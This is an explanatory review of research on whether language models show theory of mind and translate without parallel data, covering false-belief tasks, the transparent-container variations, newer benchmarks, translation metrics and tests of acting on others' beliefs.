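# Theory of mind and translation without parallel data in language models: the evidence on where they come from

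## What the two abilities are and why they are called unexplained

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict what they will do. Someone uses it, for example, when they expect a colleague to go to the wrong room because the colleague never saw the email about the change. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, correctly answer many questions of this kind. They also translate between languages. Their basic training, in which they learn to guess how a text continues, aims at neither ability. In the cases that first puzzled researchers, nobody had knowingly given the models a collection of translations. Researchers disagree about where the two abilities come from and about whether the tests for theory of mind measure it at all.

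### Next-token prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", to take an example from Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. During training a program compares this forecast with the token that really comes next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) so that the right token gets a little more probability. Written out, training lowers the sum

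−Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

over all positions t in the text, where wₜ is the token at position t. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gave the right token a probability of 1/2 adds 1 to the sum, and a model that gave it 1/8 adds 3. The formula has no term for beliefs and none for French.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, applies this procedure to a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives; given a question, it may produce more questions instead of an answer. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions paired with suitable responses and on the judgements of human raters, which makes preferred responses more likely. They then train some models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Post-training instructions can include requests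 for translation, so an assistant's good French is weak evidence of what next-token prediction achieved by itself.

A user gives a trained model a task in a prompt, which is text that the model then continues. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task. A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the task. For translation, it might contain three English sentences with their French versions, followed by a fourth English sentence for the model to translate. The examples don't change the model's parameters, but they do give it a small amount of translated text, which matters when a study claims to have measured translation without any.

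### The false-belief task

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, a story in which a character misses a change and so believes something untrue. For example, John puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Mary moves the book to a basket. John comes back, and the story stops at "John looks for the book in the". The correct next word is "box", because John still believes the book is there.

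A false-belief story needs a matching true-belief control, in which John watches Mary move the book before he leaves and the right word becomes "basket". Without the control, a model that favoured the first place in the story would seem to be following John's thoughts. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) controls for more of these shortcuts, using 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, or 192 passages in all. Every passage names each location twice, and the order of the locations varies independently of what the character knows. The last sentence either makes the belief explicit ("Sean thinks the book is in the") or leaves it implicit ("Sean goes to get the book from the"). The choice of verb could matter a good deal, because people often write that somebody "thinks" something when they suspect it is wrong.

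The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because they can be used to make predictions. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched thirty-second videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she had attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the man. They also described an alternative explanation, in which Sarah had met similar situations in her own life and merely picked the picture that completed a familiar sequence. This alternative has become important again in the debate about language models, because pretraining trains them to complete sequences.

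Critics of the chimpanzee study, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw another gap. If one animal expects another to look for chocolate in a basket, and the chocolate is in the basket, the first animal could be right just by knowing where the chocolate is, without thinking about the other's mind. As Bloom and German recount in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (2000), the remedy was to make the belief false, so that the other animal would be expected to look somewhere the chocolate is not. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test for children on this reasoning in 1983. According to their abstract, reprinted on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the children aged three to four pointed to the right place in both of two such stories, compared with 57 percent of those aged four to six and 86 percent of those aged six to nine.

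Bloom and German considered the task a poor measure of theory of mind. A child also needs memory, attention and a grasp of the question to pass it, and children who fail it still show considerable insight into other people, for instance by pretending or by following someone's gaze. Bloom and German accepted that passing is informative even where failing is not. I doubt this holds for language models, which have read far more stories than any child and might pass by a method unavailable to children. Trott and colleagues note that a model's success can be taken as evidence either that it represents beliefs or that the task is a poor test of whether anything does.

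A child can point at a box. With a language model, researchers stop the story before its last word and read off the probabilities of the two candidates. Suppose that the model gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other words. The score is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

log₂(p(box) / p(basket)) = log₂(0.6 / 0.2) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58

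Positive log-odds mean the model favours the place where John left the book. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, count an answer as correct if the log-odds are above zero in the false-belief story, and zero or below in the true-belief control. A model that returned 1.58 for both versions would get half of the answers right, even though its output did not depend on what John saw.

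These numbers can be used to measure both accuracy and sensitivity. If the log-odds were 1.58 in the false-belief story and 0.4 in the control, the model would still get the control wrong, but John's knowledge would have shifted its prediction in the right direction, which is what sensitivity measures. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for 41 models. A model can do well on sensitivity even if its accuracy is unimpressive.

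Other studies score whole tasks. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) followed each story with three questions, one about the facts and two about the character's belief, then asked the same three about a reversed version of the story in which the answers were swapped. To pass a task, a model had to answer all six correctly. A model guessing between two words would pass one task in 64, whereas under the log-odds rule it would get one answer in two right, so percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

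### Parallel data and translation scores

Conventional machine translation relies on parallel data, that is, texts paired with their translations. A dedicated English–German system might learn from tens of millions of sentence pairs taken from European Parliament proceedings, news and subtitles, according to Balashov (2025), in *Translation in the Wild*, a philosopher's study of how language models come to translate. The system needs the pairs because of the way it learns. For every English sentence x, training raises the probability of the German sentence y that a human translator wrote:

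Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

If nobody has translated x, this procedure has no target.

Apart from the x and the reversed sign, this expression is the same as the language-model formula. So when a web page has an English sentence followed by its German translation, next-token prediction on that page amounts to a translation exercise, whether or not the developers intended it. Bilingual text that enters a training corpus unintentionally is called incidental bilingualism. It appears in language textbooks and in scientific papers with abstracts in two languages. "Translation without parallel data" is therefore a loose phrase. It means that nobody deliberately supplied sentence pairs, but the corpus could have contained any number of them.

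Balashov doubts that such pairs fully explain the ability to translate. They are a very small part of the multilingual text in a corpus, and other text usually stands between a sentence and its translation. Most of the non-English text is in single-language documents, such as a German report on an event that English papers also covered. The German and English reports will seldom fall within the same stretch of text that the model processes at one time.

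Three automatic scores recur in studies of translation quality, and all of them, in their usual form, compare the system's output with a reference translation by a person. BLEU runs from 0 to 100. It takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares p₁ to p₄:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

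where B is a penalty that drops below 1 if the output is shorter than the reference. Take the reference "Mary moved the book to the basket" and the output "Mary shifted the book into the basket". Five of the seven words match and two of the six word pairs, but no sequence of three words does, so this perfectly good sentence scores zero. That is one reason why researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set. On that scale small differences count: Balashov notes that the transformer, the network design on which today's language models rest, first appeared as a way to gain two or three BLEU points.

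chrF compares sequences of characters, usually up to six long, and gives more weight to how much of the reference appears in the output than to how much of the output appears in the reference. It gives some credit for the "to" inside "into", and it is better suited to languages such as Finnish or Turkish, in which one word takes many endings. COMET is a neural network that takes the original sentence, the output and the reference, and is trained to reproduce the ratings human judges gave to earlier translations. It can score "shifted" as highly as "moved". Its scores are less reliable for languages in which it had little training, which are often the ones of most interest here.

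### How the two abilities came to be named together

The link between translation and theory of mind owes much to Kosinski's preprint. Kosinski writes that models trained to predict the next word had come to reason, do arithmetic, reproduce racism and sexism, and translate between languages, though nobody had engineered or anticipated any of this. He then proposes theory of mind as another example and reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved nearly all of his 40 stories.

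Kosinski expects this because human writing is full of people who hold different beliefs. To make sense of "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", a reader has to keep three points of view apart, and a model that could do so would predict such text better. He also uses translation as a precedent, since if one ability had appeared unplanned, another might. He cites earlier work for this precedent but does not test it, and the comparison would be much weaker if the training text turned out to be full of translations. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2024 under a more reserved title, "Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks".

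### Three meanings of "unexplained"

People who call these abilities unexplained may mean that nobody designed them, that nobody predicted them, or that nobody knows how they work. The word "emergent" has a similar range of meanings. *Position* (2023), a critical review of common claims about language models, collects several definitions of it. Under one, a property is emergent if the model shows it without explicit training for it. Under another, a property can be emergent even if the model was explicitly trained for it, provided the developers didn't know. Incidental bilingualism would fit the second definition, because the corpus trained the model in translation without anyone noticing.

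Whether anyone could have predicted an ability is a separate question from whether anyone designed it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. An ability can also be surprising because it seems out of proportion to the training text, but that surprise depends on how well anyone knows the text. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) makes the more general point that claims of emergence assume a model is not drawing on memorised data or shortcuts, and that these claims weaken the more information about the world we take language itself to carry.

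Even if researchers knew everything the training text contained, they would still not know the mechanism. Engineers know the hardware and the matrix multiplications that turn input into output, and they chose the training objective. According to Keller and Eisenmann, they don't understand the level in between, the procedure that billions of automatically tuned parameters carry out. Saying that a model "only predicts the next word" does not explain that procedure. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) generally warns against describing these systems in human terms, but it concedes that in learning to predict sequences they may have found mechanisms that deserve a higher-level description.

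Answering one of these complaints may not help with the others. For example, a count of bilingual web pages could make translation much less surprising without explaining how a network turns an English sentence into a French one.

### Four explanations

The exposure explanation holds that the ability comes from examples of the task in the training text. Incidental bilingualism supplies such examples for translation. For theory of mind, Bloom and German could already point in 2000 to hundreds of articles and chapters on the false-belief task, many of which retell the story. Researchers guard against this by writing new stories, which rules out word-for-word recall but leaves the plot familiar. The explanation also has a wider form, which should be kept separate. Psychologists have long suspected that children learn about minds partly from language, from verbs such as "know" and "believe" and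 from sentences like "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies". A model could learn from such sentences too, and what it learned might be quite general.

According to the surface-cue explanation, the score comes from shallow regularities of wording that happen to give the right answer. A false-belief story has only two plausible endings, so a weak cue such as the word "thinks" can be enough to decide between them. Surface cues are less useful in translation, because a paragraph of correct Finnish involves a long series of choices among thousands of words, and no single cue settles them. At most, surface cues could plausibly let a model copy names and numbers and carry over words that look alike in both languages.

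The internal-model explanation, the most ambitious, is that the network has built a general representation of what people believe, or of meaning across languages, because having one improves prediction. Kosinski's argument about Virginie and Floriane is an example. So is part of Balashov's account, the supposition that a model can bring together documents on the same subject in different languages although they never appeared side by side in its training data.

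The remaining explanation is that post-training creates the ability or makes an existing ability usable. Few-shot prompts can help distinguish these two possibilities. If a base model translates badly on request but well after three examples, instruction training is very unlikely to have created the skill. Trott and colleagues excluded models trained on human feedback because those models had learned from something besides the statistics of language, but the version of GPT-3 they tested had been further trained on instructions.

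The table shows what to expect under each explanation. "Activations" are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

| Explanation | Theory of mind | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Scores drop as stories depart from published ones; a model trained without such stories does worse | Quality follows the amount of bilingual text for each language pair; a model trained without that text translates badly |
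| Surface cue | Models fail the true-belief control, or fail after a small edit that changes what a character knows | Models handle names and look-alike words, and break down between languages with different scripts or word order |
| Internal model | Success extends to unfamiliar plots and to predicting actions; some activations track the character's belief apart from the facts, and altering them alters the answer | Sentences with the same meaning produce similar activations across languages; some translation survives the removal of bilingual text |
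| Post-training | Base models do poorly, and the assistants made from them do well | Base models translate poorly even with examples in the prompt, and improve sharply after instruction training |

These explanations can all be true at once. Premack and Woodruff did not object to association as an explanation, only to the claim that it was the complete one, and Balashov expects learning from bilingual passages and learning from scattered single-language documents to reinforce each other. A few bilingual pages might link "dog" to "chien", and a shared representation might extend that link to sentences no one has translated. Instruction training might then teach the model what to do when a user types "translate". In that case, one team could find that translation collapses without the bilingual pages, and another could find representations common to both languages inside the network, without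 either result refuting the other.

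## False-belief stories and other question tests given to models

### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski's first preprint had no true-belief controls, and its reviewers asked for changes. The revised test, in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), is much stricter. A model gets credit for a task only if it correctly completes 16 prompts across eight short stories.

Twenty of the 40 tasks are unexpected-transfer stories, like the one about John, Mary and the book. The other twenty are unexpected-contents stories, in which a container has the wrong label. In one of them, a bag labelled "chocolate" is full of popcorn. Sam has never seen the bag, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences, each in a fresh session. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, and the right word is "popcorn". In the second, she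 phones a friend to say what she has just found a bag full of, and the right word is "chocolate". Both words occur equally often in the story, so the model can't get the answer by picking the more frequent one.

In the three control stories, Sam has no false belief because she opens the bag and looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin rings to tell her what the bag contains and she believes it. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, making eight stories with two prompts each. A model guessing between two words would get all 16 prompts right, and so pass, on about one task in 65,000. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the false-belief stories in August 2021, so they could not have been in any of the models' training data, though similar stories very probably were.

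The smaller and older models solved none of the 40 tasks. GPT-3-davinci-002, from January 2022, solved 5 percent. GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, released over the following fourteen months, solved 20 percent each, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 percent. These models are now more than three years old and their scores are out of date, but the scores still matter because most of the later argument is about them.

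GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90 percent of the tasks with the original stories. Rewriting the stories to remove unintended clues lowered its score to 60 percent, and adding the controls lowered it to 20 percent. Some of the second drop occurred because more prompts gave the model more chances to make a mistake. But much of what looked like tracking beliefs must have been a tendency to answer as if the character were wrong. GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95 percent to 75 percent.

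Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, the model predicted that Sam would find popcorn in the bag, and this prediction didn't change. Its prediction of what she would tell her friend was in the bag also began at popcorn, but it moved towards chocolate when the story mentioned the label and became certain once the story said that she didn't look inside. A single verbal cue would not easily make the two predictions diverge just when the story gives Sam reason to hold a false belief.

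Two of his other comparisons are weaker evidence. He matches GPT-4's 75 percent to the performance of six-year-olds, using a meta-analysis of 178 studies, but the children in those studies did not have to get eight stories right to earn one point. He also reports a correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores on the two kinds of task, and takes this as evidence that both depend on a single ability. But most of the eleven models scored zero on both, and GPT-4 scored far higher than the rest on both. Almost any two language tests would correlate strongly across such a group. GPT-4 also solved 90 percent of the contents tasks but only 60 percent of the transfer tasks.

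Kosinski accepts that remembered stories and unknown patterns of wording probably explain some of the correct answers, but he argues that they can't explain all the correct answers, because a remembered ending would be wrong in the controls.

### Hints, irony and faux pas

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the research had used false-belief stories, and mostly with GPT models. These stories are a narrow basis for claims about a whole ability. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. Besides false beliefs, they tested irony, hints (a friend near a closed window remarks that it's hot), "strange stories" about people who say things that aren't literally true, and faux pas. They gave each test to about 50 people and to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B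 (an open-weight model from Meta), using 15 separate chats for each model. Including the follow-up experiments, 1,907 people took part.

Models and people both got nearly every false-belief question right. GPT-4 scored above the human group on irony, hints and strange stories. It scored well below them on faux pas, and GPT-3.5 scored close to zero. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on the other tests, beat the humans on faux pas with a perfect score in all but one run.

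In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get some new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. The GPT models identified that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew, they usually answered that the story didn't give enough information. Only two of 349 answers were that the speaker knew.

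Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: the models might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, they might produce several possibilities without ranking them, or they might identify the most likely answer but not commit to it. The researchers therefore asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. With this wording, GPT-4 got every item right.

"Didn't know" was the right answer to every item in that test, so a model that always assumed ignorance would also have scored 100 percent. The team therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that she did, or neither. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction each time. In the neutral version, 42 of its 90 answers expressed uncertainty, compared with 28 of 303 from people. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers whether the story was neutral or suggested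 that the speaker knew. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those that had none. Its perfect score on the original test came at least partly from a bias that happened to match the correct answers.

The experiment shows fairly clearly that GPT-4 could make the inference about Lisa. The reason for its reluctance is less certain. Strachan and colleagues suspect it comes from the additional training OpenAI uses to try to stop its models from making things up, but they had no version of GPT-4 without that training to compare. If they are right, post-training here hid an ability the model had.

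Keller and Eisenmann report another objection, that GPT-4 had probably been trained on the published tests. Strachan and colleagues had written new items for each published test, with the same logic but different content. The models generally did as well on the new items as on the published ones, and the only clear drop was in GPT-3.5's score on the faux pas test. This rules out recall of the exact wording as the main reason for the scores, though a model could still have learned the form of the tests.

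### Beliefs about beliefs

"John thinks the book is in the box" describes a first-order belief, and "Mary thinks that John thinks the book is in the box" describes a second-order one. Street, Siy and colleagues tested models on such statements up to the sixth order in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. According to the summary in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), the best models reached adult level, and GPT-4 did better than the adults at the sixth order.

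Other results from the same period were less favourable. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which models did worse with each added level. Another study that year compared eleven models with children aged seven to ten, and found that models trained to follow instructions could outperform the children. But according to Keller and Eisenmann, even GPT-4 passed the standard second-order story in that study and then sometimes failed when the researchers reworded it or changed the plot.

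A language model's success at the sixth order may also depend on access to the text rather than insight into minds. The model has the whole text available as it answers, while a person who hears that Anna hopes that Ben suspects that Carla knows something has to hold every clause in memory. Ordinary stories seldom require so much nesting. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) annotated beliefs in short social stories only up to the third order, because the stories gave too little reliable evidence for anything deeper.

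### The transparent container

Soon after Kosinski's preprint appeared, Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, took two of its tasks and made small changes that removed the false belief. In one variant, the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn and the label should no longer have mattered. GPT-3.5 still put a 95 percent probability on "chocolate". Other variants changed which character the question was about, for example to the one who had moved the object and therefore knew where it was.

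Kosinski replied that a few failures chosen by a critic don't show how often a model fails, which was a fair objection to evidence from eight stories. Natalie Shapira and colleagues then tested Ullman's changes systematically. On the transparent-container stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each gave the right answer only 18.8 percent of the time. A model guessing between the two options would be right about half the time, so these models were following the label rather than guessing.

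In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and Jones (2024) tried to find where the models went wrong. People reading the transparent-container story make several small inferences without noticing them. Anyone can see into a transparent container, someone reading its label is looking at it, and someone looking at ice cream recognises it as ice cream. The researchers added these inferences to the text one at a time and measured how much each helped. They used 14 stories and sampled 20 answers per story from each model. In every story the woman is delighted to have found the container, and the model has to pick which of two foods she loves eating.

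| Text of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| The container is transparent and "anyone can see inside of" it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
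| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |
| She reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

The last two rows are controls for the 90 percent result. "Recognises what is inside" lengthens the story, puts more words between the label and the answer, and mentions the woman's mind, and any of these changes alone might have helped. "Recognises what it says" has almost the same length and wording but adds no useful information, and GPT-4 stayed at 27 percent. "Visualises" mentions her mind without saying that she knows the contents. It raised GPT-4 to 56 percent, so mentioning mental states accounts for some of the gain but not all of it.

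Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match patterns, since their stories were no more similar to Kosinski's than the ones it had failed. They also call its ability less robust than a human's. Keller and Eisenmann interpret the study more generously. They attribute many of the errors to limited knowledge of the physical world, because a model trained only on text has no visual experience of things like transparent bags.

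The results don't support that reading very well. If transparency had been the problem, telling GPT-4 that anyone could see into the container should have helped, but it made no difference. This also counts against Kosinski's suggestion that GPT-3-davinci-003 might not have understood the word "transparent". The largest gain came from stating that the woman recognised what she saw, which is a fact about her mind. Working out what somebody knows from what they could see is arguably a central part of theory of mind, as Pi and colleagues point out, so a story that supplies this step leaves the model less to do.

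GPT-4 could sometimes infer that a character who looked inside a container knew what was there. In Kosinski's control, where Sam "opens the bag and looks inside", it predicted 88.5 percent of the time that she would report popcorn. Both studies used the June 2023 version, but their scores aren't strictly comparable. Kosinski asked what Sam would tell a friend, whereas Pi and colleagues asked what a delighted woman loves to eat, which also requires an inference about her tastes. Still, GPT-4 seems to have inferred knowledge much more readily from looking *inside* a container than from looking *at* one.

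### Does Ullman's argument go through?

Ullman argued, roughly, that someone who works out beliefs from what people can see will realise that a transparent bag shows its contents. The model passes the original story but fails this one, so by this argument it wasn't working out beliefs in the original either. What it was doing was "probably not Theory-of-Mind", in the words Keller and Eisenmann quote.

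Ullman's argument assumes that people find the variants trivial. Strachan and colleagues tested this with 757 participants. The GPT models again did badly, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Those failures don't mean that the participants had no theory of mind, since they may have read carelessly or expected the familiar plot. Strachan and colleagues add that the alterations change the physical situation as well as the mental one, so a wrong answer doesn't show which change the person or model overlooked. A failure counts against a model only on stories that people reliably get right, and there are fewer of those than Ullman supposed.

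Failure on the variant leaves open how a model passed the original story. A model could fail the transparent-bag story because it always repeats the label, or because it tracks what characters know only when the text says so plainly, for instance that they looked inside or that a cousin told them. Kosinski's controls help to separate these cases. GPT-3-davinci-003, the model Ullman tested, solved only 20 percent of the tasks with controls, so Ullman's suspicion looks largely justified for that model. GPT-4 passed most of the controls but still failed the transparent-bag story, which fits the second case better. Its method worked across a fair range of stories but failed when it had to infer a person's knowledge from an incidental detail.

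Kosinski's most general defence is that no experiment can prove the absence of theory of mind, since a failed test only means that the researcher hasn't found it yet. This is statistically true, but the same argument would protect any claim of this sort from any evidence. It also doesn't account for how the models failed. A score of 20 percent on questions with two options, where guessing would average 50 percent, is evidence of a particular mistaken rule of trusting the label unless the story plainly overrules it.

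Ullman's view seems to have shifted a little. In 2025, he wrote with Hu and Sosa that stories designed to make models fail can add extra difficulties, so that they measure general reasoning more than theory of mind. Bloom and German had made the same complaint about using the original false-belief task with young children.

### What the tests measure

In July 2025 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter by Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) about Kosinski's study. They invoke Morgan's Canon, the rule in animal research that a behaviour should not be attributed to a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Given the sudden jump in scores, they think it likely that developers had trained the newer models on theory-of-mind tasks or engineered them to pass. They offer no direct evidence for this, but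 they propose a way to test it. A specially trained model should attribute false beliefs even to characters who have none, for example when a container is transparent.

GPT-4 had already shown this pattern. But a model whose training text happened to include hundreds of false-belief stories from the internet would probably show it too, so the test can't distinguish deliberate training from accidental exposure. Their other proposal, to use tasks whose whole pattern differs from the published ones, is better. Kosinski had changed the people and objects but kept the plots. He doesn't appear to have published a reply, but his study contains part of one, since he expects theory of mind to come from exposure to text about people who hold different beliefs. Showing that the training text was full of such stories would therefore not refute him. It would count more against his view if models could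 handle only those plots.

Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to an ambiguity about what it means to "have" theory of mind. It could mean that a model infers the same mental states as people do from the same observations, or that it also uses the same procedure to infer them. They compare this to multiplication, where a machine could give correct products by looking them up in a table, without any of the steps people learn at school. A stricter claim is that the shared procedure is theory-like, meaning that it contains a model of how mental states produce actions and works backwards from an action to the most likely mental state. Psychologists disagree about whether people do it this way. People may instead imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go straight from visible features to a judgement.

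A high score on a question test does not show what procedure a model used to produce its answers. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which researchers put a red dot on the forehead of an animal or a child and infer that it recognises itself if it looks in a mirror and touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever its camera registers a red dot. This would not show that the robot recognises itself, but the test could still be useful for children.

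On their account, the optimists have mostly shown that models give the same answers as people, while the sceptics have mostly tried to show that models reach those answers differently, so both can be right. This distinction is helpful but a little too tidy, because Ullman's evidence also consists of answers. He found that models' answers differed from people's on a wider range of stories, and from this he inferred that they use a different procedure. Testing more stories can rule out crude procedures, as the controls ruled out "the character is always wrong" for GPT-4, but it can't show which of the remaining procedures a model uses.

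The false-belief task may also not be the same test for a model as for a child. Children know where the object really is and have to set that knowledge aside to say where somebody else will look. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a language model may not face this conflict, because it has no body or point of view of its own. If so, it could do well on the task without being skilled at working out what others think, and comparing its score with a six-year-old's would mean little.

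### Newer models and harder tests

The published scores on the transparent-container stories seem to stop with models from 2023, and nobody appears to have released a comparable run on the leading models of 2026. A pass would now be hard to interpret. The stories have been public for three years, and Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which companies update their closed models using newly invented test items. A later version then looks more sophisticated even though it computes its answers the same way.

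Researchers have mostly moved on to other material. *CogToM* (2026) has six kinds of task on belief alone, including misunderstandings and beliefs about beliefs, and another seven on non-literal language. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on white lies. In a typical white lie, from the older strange stories, Helen wants a rabbit for a present, gets encyclopedias, and tells her parents that they're just what she wanted. To understand her, a reader has to notice both that she is lying and that she wants to spare her parents' feelings.

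*TactfulToM* has 100 long conversations in which someone tells a lie. Characters come and go, so some know the truth, some have heard only the lie, and some know why the speaker told it. The 6,700 questions cover who knows what, why the speaker lied, and who could see through the lie. All the models tested, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, did substantially worse than people. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 write out intermediate steps before answering, but this did not consistently help. Liu and colleagues found that models could often track who knew what and still miss the motive for the lie. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may do better.

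OmniToM addresses a weakness common to all these tests, that a single right answer reveals little about how a model understood the story. In an example from Bawatneh and colleagues, Alice puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but get wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob didn't see the move, so he should assume that Alice also thinks the ball is in the box. OmniToM therefore asks the model to list every character's beliefs and then label each one in seven ways, such as whether it is true, how the character came by it and who else has access to the information. The benchmark contains 895 stories and 22,343 beliefs, about 25 per story.

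The best model reached 85.95 percent on labelling. On listing, the highest score was 61.63 on a measure called F1, which combines precision P (how much of the model's list is correct) with recall R (how much of the reference list it found):

F1 = 100 × 2PR / (P + R)

A model that found half of the reference beliefs, with 60 percent of its own entries correct, would score about 54.5. Models did worse when they had to turn facts in the story into particular characters' beliefs, and several labelling errors concerned who had access to which information. GPT-4 failed at a similar point in the transparent-container stories, although the models and the method are quite different.

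The listing score of 61.63 measures agreement with reference lists of the beliefs that matter in each story. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote those lists, after Bawatneh and colleagues had compared candidate models on 21 stories annotated by people. A model might leave out a belief because it is too obvious to mention, and still use it correctly when asked. The score is better evidence of where models have difficulty than of how much theory of mind they have.

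*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* by Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also tests newer models, using two games instead of stories. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the player's expectations. Sohail and colleagues ran GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025 and compared them with 67 people. GPT-5 earned about as much as the people, with a mean payoff of 26.6, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini earned between 14.2 and 18.5. In the other game, rock-paper-scissors against opponents of increasing sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned and outperformed the 184 human players.

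Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of different strategies to the choices, from simple learning by reward to anticipating how one's own moves will influence the opponent. This comes closer to answering Hu and colleagues' question about procedure, though it still infers the procedure from behaviour. The strategy of anticipating influence fitted people's choices in the inspection game best.

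Prompting the weaker models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own raised all their payoffs, and GPT-4.1 reached 27.8, level with the human group. Accurate prediction may not explain all of these gains, because only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 although its predictions were about as accurate as chance, and Gemini's rose from 14.2 to 22.4 although its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so some of the improvement may have come from being less predictable.

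## Tests in which the model must act on what others believe

Someone who can say that John wrongly thinks the book is in the box will usually also tell him that Mary has moved it, if they want to help him. Answering a question about John's belief is easier in one respect, because the question mentions the belief. To help him unprompted, a person has to notice that he is mistaken and act on it. People who can do one can normally do the other, so psychologists can learn a lot from answers alone. But a language model might answer questions about beliefs correctly and ignore beliefs the rest of the time.

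Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish between literal and functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do, think or want. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour rationally to that agent. Riemer and colleagues argue that most published tests, including those of Kosinski and of Strachan and colleagues, measure only the literal kind. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls this difference the "Knowing-Doing Gap".

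### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a player misses by not responding to its partner in the best way:

Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the player earned in round t and r*ₜ is what the best possible strategy would have earned. Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move, say rock. A player earns one point for a win, loses one for a loss and gets nothing for a tie. Always playing paper therefore has a regret of zero, while choosing at random has an average regret of 1 per round.

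The base version of Llama-2-70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8 percent of the time, but its regret was 0.97 per round. Playing the winning reply to its own predictions would have reduced that to about 0.05. A simple learning program with no knowledge of language had a regret of 0.08. The chat version of the model predicted slightly less accurately but had a slightly lower regret, 0.86. Riemer and colleagues found the same pattern at all three sizes of Llama-2, which would suggest that post-training helps a model act on its predictions, but the margins of error overlap.

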